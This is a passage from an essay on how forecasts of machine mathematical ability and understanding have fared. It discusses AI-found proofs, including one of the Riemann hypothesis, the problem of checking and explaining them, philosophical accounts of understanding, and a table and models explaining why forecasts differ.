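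Judgements in this area have quickly become outdated. Williamson writes that as recently as two years ago, many mathematicians, including himself, predicted that language models would not give them useful answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he was reporting that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks.

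Researchers can also look inside a model instead of judging only its answers. Park describes a small neural network that learned to add numbers as on a clock, and Williamson gives the size of the clock as 113 hours, so that $100+20$ comes to 7. When researchers took the network apart, they found that it had not memorised the sums. It had turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations with identities such as

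$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. Nobody had taught it this method. Evidence like this is close to what Avigad wants from an account of understanding, because it identifies the representation that produces the right answers. Nobody can yet do the same for a leading language model at work on a research problem. Park adds that the researchers could interpret the small network only because they already knew the mathematics it was using.

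### Proofs that nobody can explain

Tao's July 2026 public lecture in Philadelphia, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, was about what would happen if machines could do a good deal of research. He said that mathematicians want correct solutions to problems, but they also want people to be able to follow the solutions, use the ideas in their own work and eventually teach them from textbooks. These goals used to advance together because whoever found a proof usually understood it and could explain it. In the written version, he predicts that if machines produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, mathematics will suffer from "proof indigestion".

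This had already begun on a small scale. By August the public database of Erdős's problems contained dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert had volunteered to check many of them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them. Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, by He's count. In First Proof's second trial, thirty specialists had refereed the solutions to ten problems. At that rate, refereeing solutions to all 372 would take more than a thousand specialists.

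Tao observes that mathematicians are starting to trust Lean where they used to trust referees. Lean can do much of the work of checking a proof, but it doesn't help anyone see why the theorem is true. He proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if a computer has checked it.

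By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete in early December, because even Alpöge was not an expert in all of it and Rubinstein had not finished his explanation. Tao's rule may be too strict as a definition of proof. If the Lean proof is correct, the results that depended on the hypothesis are now theorems whether or not anyone can give the talk. The rule works better as a standard for publication, since it gives authors a reason to explain their proofs.

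Enayat describes what mathematics loses without an explanation, drawing on a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly stated mathematical question. The limits on decision procedures that Church and Turing found rule out such a machine, but Rav used it to ask why mathematicians bother with proofs. He answered that proofs contain methods, concepts and connections to other problems that aren't stated in the theorem. A field that collected only the answers would have many more theorems but few new ideas about how to prove others.

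Explanations also depend on experts. Nine mathematicians were able to check and simplify the unit-distance proof before OpenAI announced it because they already knew the number theory it used. Park worries that the United States is training fewer such people. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a cut of 30%. Park attributes these cuts mainly to disruption in government funding and only partly to a belief that machines will do the work. Klowden and Tao also see a risk that students will use AI for their coursework and never develop the skills themselves. If the number of experts falls while the number of proofs rises, much of the new literature could have no human readers who understand it.

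All this concerns what people understand. A proof that no mathematician understands might be clear to the machine that found it, or it might be the result of a long search that the machine could not explain any better than mathematicians could.

Asking a machine to explain a proof tests whether it understands it, and the results so far are mixed. Tao complains that AI systems write at length about trivial steps and pass quickly over the most interesting ones, and First Proof's referees found the same. The fault may lie in how models have learned to write rather than in an inability to tell which steps matter, since GPT-5.4 could always pick out the main idea when Xing and colleagues asked for it. Tao also warns against prose that is too smooth, because readers of human proofs can often locate the difficulty from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma.

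A good teacher must also know how a learner is likely to go wrong. *MalruleLib* (2026) tested this by showing models a student's mistake and asking what the student would answer on a different type of question. For example, a student who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms would say that $1/2+1/3=2/5$. The models solved 66% of the problems themselves but predicted the student's wrong answer only 41% of the time, or 47% when they could see the student's working.

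If a machine became good at explaining proofs, people would understand more of what machines prove, and there would be evidence that the machine understood the mathematics. To explain a proof to sceptical experts, it would have to outline the argument, say why each assumption is necessary, and answer unscripted questions. On the ability account, these are some of the abilities that make up understanding. But this would be evidence only about the system that gave the explanation. Rubinstein is using three companies' models to explain a proof that one of them, Claude, helped to find, so a clear account from him would be little evidence that Claude understood the proof when it wrote it.

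### What would put a date on machine understanding

On the ability account, the date to forecast is when a machine first passes a suitable examination. The examiners could choose ten new theorems from different fields, with proofs too recent to be in the machine's training data. For each theorem, the machine would have to explain the proof to specialists, find an error the examiners had planted in another version of the proof, reject a false variant of the theorem, and extend the result to a case the original proof didn't cover. A group of research mathematicians would take the same examination, and the judges wouldn't know whose answers they were reading. The machine would pass if it did as well as the mathematicians.

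The examiners would have to set the tasks in advance. Klowden and Tao say that the ability to explain and defend a proof still worked as a marker of understanding in March 2026. They also ask whether people would "move the goalposts" once machines could do this, as they did after machines won at chess. If a forecaster has written down which abilities she counts as understanding, she can't add another after a machine has passed.

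On Thurston's account, understanding belongs to the community of mathematicians, so a forecasting question has to be about a particular result. For the Riemann hypothesis, the date could be when a mathematician who had no part in the proof first explains it fully without a machine's help and other specialists accept the explanation. A stricter test would require someone to use the proof's methods on another problem, or a textbook to include the argument. These events are easy enough to observe, but they would date human understanding of one proof. However many occurred, they would not show that machines understood mathematics. That would require mathematicians to accept machines as members of their community, which is partly a decision about whom to include.

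Others believe that understanding requires conscious experience. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for a related view in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the man follows the rules to return answers that read like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and room. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not know what any of the characters meant.

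Searle's thought experiment also applies to mathematics if formal proofs replace Chinese. Someone who accepts his conclusion won't be persuaded by the examination, because a machine without conscious experience could give exactly the same answers as one with it. Asking the machine whether it has experiences wouldn't help either, since a model trained on human writing could describe an inner life whether or not it had one.

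To put a date on understanding in this sense, researchers would first need a well-supported theory of which physical systems are conscious. They could then look for the first machine that met the theory's conditions and could also do mathematics, though it might have existed for years before anyone knew. Penrose's theory would exclude every ordinary computer, because he thinks awareness depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. He leaves open that people might build another kind of device that uses those processes. Until most researchers accept such a theory, two people who bet on when a machine will consciously understand a proof would have no way to decide who had won.

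## Why the forecasts differ

Apart from those about conscious understanding, most forecasts can be compared, and the table lists the main ones in order of date.

| Forecaster | Stated | Target for machines | Forecast | Main ground | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | discover and prove an important new theorem | by 1967 | heuristic search in logic | missed, then met between 1976 and 2026, depending on the reading |
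| Lucas | 1961 | prove everything people could prove | never | Gödel's theorem | open |
| Gowers | 2000 | transform research in pure mathematics | by 2100 | habits of working mathematicians | under way, on a loose reading |
| Kontsevich | 2014 | do mathematics at human level | within his lifetime | Kolmogorov's estimate | open |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | match the best Putnam entrants | median about 2050 | researchers' judgement | met by November 2025 |
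| Christiano | 2021 | win Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | review of past contests | met in July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | win Olympiad gold by 2025 | at least 16% | sudden advances are hard to rule out | met in July 2025 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | routinely find and prove top-journal theorems | median 2045 | researchers' judgement | disputed |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | solve a long-standing problem without help | median 2050 | researchers' judgement | probably met in May 2026 |
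| Litt | March 2025 | write *Annals*-level papers by 2030 | below 25% | long tasks, unclear rewards | open, but he expects to lose |
| Hilton | 2025 | prove what would take a person ten years | serious possibility by 2029 to 2033 | training against a checker | open |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | solve or help to solve a prize problem | 60% by 2040 | experts' judgement | met in November 2026 |
| Tsimerman | July 2026 | do mathematics better than mathematicians | by July 2028 | earlier barriers fell | open |
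| Klainerman | October 2026 | take over the creative side of mathematics | doubtful, no date | no score for a good definition | open |
| Tao | October 2026 | prove the Riemann hypothesis with people | "maybe 2050" | needs more than current AI | met in November 2026 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | none (a proof by anyone counts) | median 2035 | users' judgement | met the same month |

Most of these forecasts differ in several ways. Tsimerman and Klainerman have different targets, employers and views of what training can achieve, so comparing their dates doesn't show which difference matters. Pairs of forecasts that differ in only one respect are more informative, but they are rare.

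### Different targets

The AI Impacts survey comes closest to isolating the effect of the target on the forecast, because it assigned tasks to respondents at random. Apart from chance, the five-year gap between its two 2023 medians therefore reflects the difference between the tasks.

Two prediction markets seem to show a much larger effect. On 28 October 2025, Besiroglu's market on *Annals*-level papers by March 2030 stood at 63%. A day later, Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* stood at 19%. The second market's target is much harder, since the machine must solve any problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve and that fits on a sheet of paper.

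But the second market also has a condition. It is void if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human abilities in every area, arrives first. Suppose traders gave AGI a 40% chance of doing so, and assumed that it could solve all these problems too. Their overall probability for the target would then be

$$0.4+0.6\times0.19\approx0.51.$$

In this example, the condition accounts for 32 of the 44 percentage points of difference between the two markets, so the pair is weaker evidence about the target than it seems.

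Some forecasts look far apart but nearly agree. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 58% chance that another prize problem would be solved before 2028. That July their median date for the Riemann hypothesis was 2044, about 19 years away. Suppose each of the six unsolved prize problems had an even chance of falling within 19 years, independently of the others and at a constant rate. The chance of at least one solution in three years would be

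$$1-2^{-6\times3/19}\approx0.48.$$

Most of the apparent disagreement is the difference between one named problem and any of six.

One person can also give different answers for different targets. In February 2026, Litt expected to lose his bet on papers. That September, according to an investment firm's online summary of his conversation with Li (Li and Litt, 2026), he thought models still struggled with theory-building and finding the right questions. His September remarks describe existing models, so they are not a second forecast.

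For some mathematicians, the goal was always conceptual understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports an open letter in which twenty-five of them called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for that understanding. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said after the Riemann proof that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Someone who holds this view can accept that the proof is correct without expecting machines to understand mathematics any sooner.

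### Autonomy, cost and the judge

The small market from February 2026 on who would prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 nearly isolates the effect of requiring AI to work alone. The same traders gave 20% to people working with AI and 3% to AI alone. However, only one of these outcomes could win, so a trader who thought AI could find a proof alone by 2028 might still have expected a collaboration to find one first. The gap therefore probably exaggerates the effect.

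Forecasters also define autonomy differently. Another market on Manifold requires a machine to produce the main ideas and the proof without step-by-step guidance, but it excludes systems that the public can't use. OpenAI's unit-distance model seems to have worked that autonomously, but it wouldn't have counted because it was an internal model.

OpenAI's results show how a cost limit can affect which results count, though no two of these forecasts differ only in cost. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computing for its work on the prize problems, which produced the Navier–Stokes result. A month later it released solutions to hundreds of other problems. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the model, presumably the same one, used an average of three hours of computing per solution, mostly from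 a single prompt. The $100,000 limit in Litt's bet would probably exclude the Navier–Stokes result but allow most of the others.

The October release also gives a rough success rate. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, or roughly one group for every eleven attempts. A forecast that a machine will solve *some* open problems is much easier to meet than one that it will solve most of those it tries.

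The choice of judge can change a forecast date by years, even for the same proof. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the programs they used have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. A forecast that named the Clay Institute as its judge could not be resolved before the end of 2028 under Clay's present rules.

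### Years or probabilities

Of the explanations for why the forecasts differ, the form of the question has the best experimental evidence. AI Impacts found that respondents' answers implied much earlier dates when it gave them a probability and asked for the year than when it gave them a year and asked for the probability. The table mixes both forms with others, such as Hilton's "serious possibility".

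Converting the probability of success by a given date into a median date requires an assumption about how the probability rises over time. In November 2021, Metaculus users gave the IMO Grand Challenge an 8% chance of being achieved by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Someone who gave the same 8% but assumed a constant chance of success each year until it was achieved would have a median around 2055, about 16 years later.

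### Recent trends and long experience

In his lecture notes from October 2026, Williamson describes a disagreement among people who have seen the same results. Several mathematicians told him that AI companies would soon lose interest in mathematics, and many seemed to expect the subject to return to roughly what it had been for fifty years. He calls this wishful thinking and expects the systems to keep improving. Neither side gives a date, but they put different weight on the last few months.

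People who extrapolate have some unusually regular trends to work with. Williamson describes the scaling laws, which relate a language model's error in predicting text to its size and the amount of text used to train it:

$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the error, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the constants from experiments. Increasing $N$ and $D$ shrinks the two fractions, but $L_\infty$ remains because nobody can predict text perfectly.

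This formula predicts $L$ well, but not which mathematical problems a model with a given error can solve. For mathematics, Williamson therefore relies on benchmarks and METR's measurements of task length. A forecaster still has to judge whether trends in these measures will carry over to research, and experience of research is relevant to that judgement.

In an interview reproduced in Sina Finance's *菲尔兹奖获得者提出 两年之内AI全面超越人类数学家* (2026), Kontsevich said that AI had developed far faster than he expected, but that nobody could be sure whether machines would overtake mathematicians within two years. Tsimerman is sure they will, but he also works for OpenAI and specialises in a different kind of mathematics, so the two men differ in more than their attitude to trends.

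An impressive result won't change a forecast if the forecaster already expected something like it. Andrew Blumberg, one of First Proof's organisers, said that Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had not changed his view of what AI could do. His reason, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, is that there are too many polynomials for people to check but machines can search them easily. That is a reasonable response to one counterexample, but it would be more convincing if he had predicted which conjectures machines would refute.

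### One training method or two

Tsimerman and Deng received the same medal and answered the same question at the same press conference. One of their main disagreements is about whether machines that have learned to prove theorems will soon learn to build theories. Their targets also differ, since Deng allowed mathematicians to redefine technical details, so comparing their forecasts doesn't completely isolate the disagreement about building theories.

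Litt leaves the question open. In the essay that Marginal Revolution reproduces, he writes that mathematical research relies on analogies and other non-rigorous work, and that nobody yet knows how well models can do such work.

A simple example shows how much a forecast date can depend on whether the present training method is enough for theory-building. Let $p$ be the probability that it is. Suppose the median wait is 2 years if the method is enough and 30 years if it isn't, because machines would then need a method that nobody has found yet. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any forecaster.

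Suppose that in either case, success is equally likely in each year that remains. With a median wait of $m$ years, the chance of still waiting after $t$ years is then $2^{-t/m}$. A forecaster who doesn't know which case is real has to average the two, so the overall chance of still waiting is

$$S(t)=p\,2^{-t/2}+(1-p)\,2^{-t/30}.$$

The median is the value of $t$ at which $S(t)=1/2$. Writing $x=2^{-t/30}$ turns the equation into

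$$p\,x^{15}+(1-p)\,x=\tfrac12,$$

which is easy to solve numerically. The table also shows how each forecaster's view would change after six years without success.

| Probability that present training is enough | Median wait | Probability after six years without success | Further median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 years | 36% | 11 years |
| 40% | 9.3 years | 9% | 26 years |
| 20% | 20 years | 3% | 28 years |

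The forecasters at 80% and 20% can agree about every result so far and about how long each method would take, but their medians still differ by nearly two decades. Olympiad medals and the Riemann proof do little to settle their disagreement, because both expected machines to do well where a program can check the answer.

Waiting changes the forecasters' probabilities more than it narrows the gap between their dates. The third column gives the updated probability that present training is enough, which is $p\,2^{-6/2}$ divided by $S(6)$. The most optimistic forecaster started with a median of less than three years but, after six years without success, would expect to wait another eleven. That forecaster would be updating correctly on the original assumptions, though to others it could look like postponing a failed prediction.

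The sceptic's date depends mostly on the 30-year median wait for the unknown method, the number with the least evidence behind it. If that wait were 60 years, the sceptic's median would double to about 41 years, while the optimist's would stay below three. The model also assumes that theory-building will eventually arrive. Including the possibility that it never does would make all the dates later.

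### Knowledge and interests

On the question about Olympiad gold, the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a higher probability than the superforecasters (8.6% against 2.3%). Knowing the field seems to have helped, although both groups did badly. The experts' forecast may also have been higher because people who choose to work on AI are more optimistic about it to begin with.

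Knowing more mathematics doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Tao's guess for the Riemann hypothesis was about 15 years later than the Metaculus median recorded a few weeks after it. But the two forecasts had different targets, so the forecasters' knowledge isn't the only difference between them.

Mathematicians also know different parts of the subject. In *Requiem for a Field?*, Woit says he has no idea whether Tsimerman is right about problem-solving, because he has never been interested in the kind of problem-solving Tsimerman does. A reader replied that Tsimerman meant problems that come up in research, not contest problems. So even professional mathematicians may need to agree on what "problem-solving" means before they compare forecasts.

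The best evidence of how financial interests affect forecasts would come from people who stated a date both before and after joining an AI company, with few new results in between, but nobody has done this. Woit notes that Tsimerman explained his views in an exchange with Litt before announcing his move to OpenAI, but Tsimerman could already have been considering the job. Mathematicians have interests too, since people who have spent their lives learning to prove theorems have good reason to hope that machines won't make the skill less valuable.

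### When people made the forecasts

Litt gave two views of his bet, eleven months apart. The forecaster, target and deadline were the same, so comparing the two views nearly isolates the effect of when a forecast is made. But some of the change came from Litt correcting his view of models that already existed, not from new progress.

In March 2025, the month of the bet, Litt posted a joke about someone who thinks AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but Apple won't have a Siri based on a language model until 2027. Zvi now gives him credit for it.

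Descriptions of current models can go out of date even faster. Litt compared solved research problems to contest problems in January 2026, and the comparison was obsolete by May, as Alberto recounts in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) quotes the mathematician Lee Kyu-hwan, who in November 2025 compared AI to a clever graduate student and thought it might reach postdoctoral level within a few years. Six months later, Gowers was ready to recommend the unit-distance proof to the *Annals*.

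When Williamson began preparing his July lecture in early May 2026, he still thought he needed several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in their research. The difference between a 2023 survey and Tsimerman's July 2026 forecast therefore reflects almost three years of new evidence as well as disagreement between people.

### Whether the errors run one way

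Forecasters were too pessimistic about MATH scores, the Putnam, Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis, while Simon and Newell were too optimistic. The way forecasts resolve would produce some of this pattern even if the forecasts were well judged, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people have learned to be too cautious.

A target that machines meet early shows at once that the median date was too late. If they meet it late, nobody can say so until the median date has passed. Suppose that at the end of 2020 forecasters chose a hundred unrelated targets, each with a well-judged median of 2040 and an equal chance of success in every remaining year. By the end of 2026, machines would have met about

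$$100\left(1-2^{-6/20}\right)\approx19$$

of them. All nineteen forecasts would look too late, and none of the other eighty-one could yet look too early. The survey medians of 2045 and 2050 are like this, as are most forecasts of the Riemann proof. Tsimerman's forecast can't fail before July 2028.

Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer sample. Those on MATH and Olympiad gold were too pessimistic, but Christiano was right to doubt that a machine would solve the hardest Olympiad problem under his conditions by 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a prize problem would be solved that year, which was too optimistic. These forecasts still tended to be too cautious, but much less uniformly than the famous cases.

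The choice of subjects matters too. People are more likely to look up old forecasts about a problem after a machine has solved it than while it remains open. This bias is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out in advance. A selection of forecasts from the 1950s would look different. Simon's chess prediction, for example, was much too early.

The recent misses aren't independent either. Most of the forecasters who were too pessimistic about Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis failed to anticipate how quickly language models would improve at mathematics once developers trained them with reinforcement learning. Several misses with one cause are weaker evidence of a general habit of pessimism than the same number with different causes. If progress slowed before 2028, people who had responded to these misses by moving every date earlier could all be wrong together.
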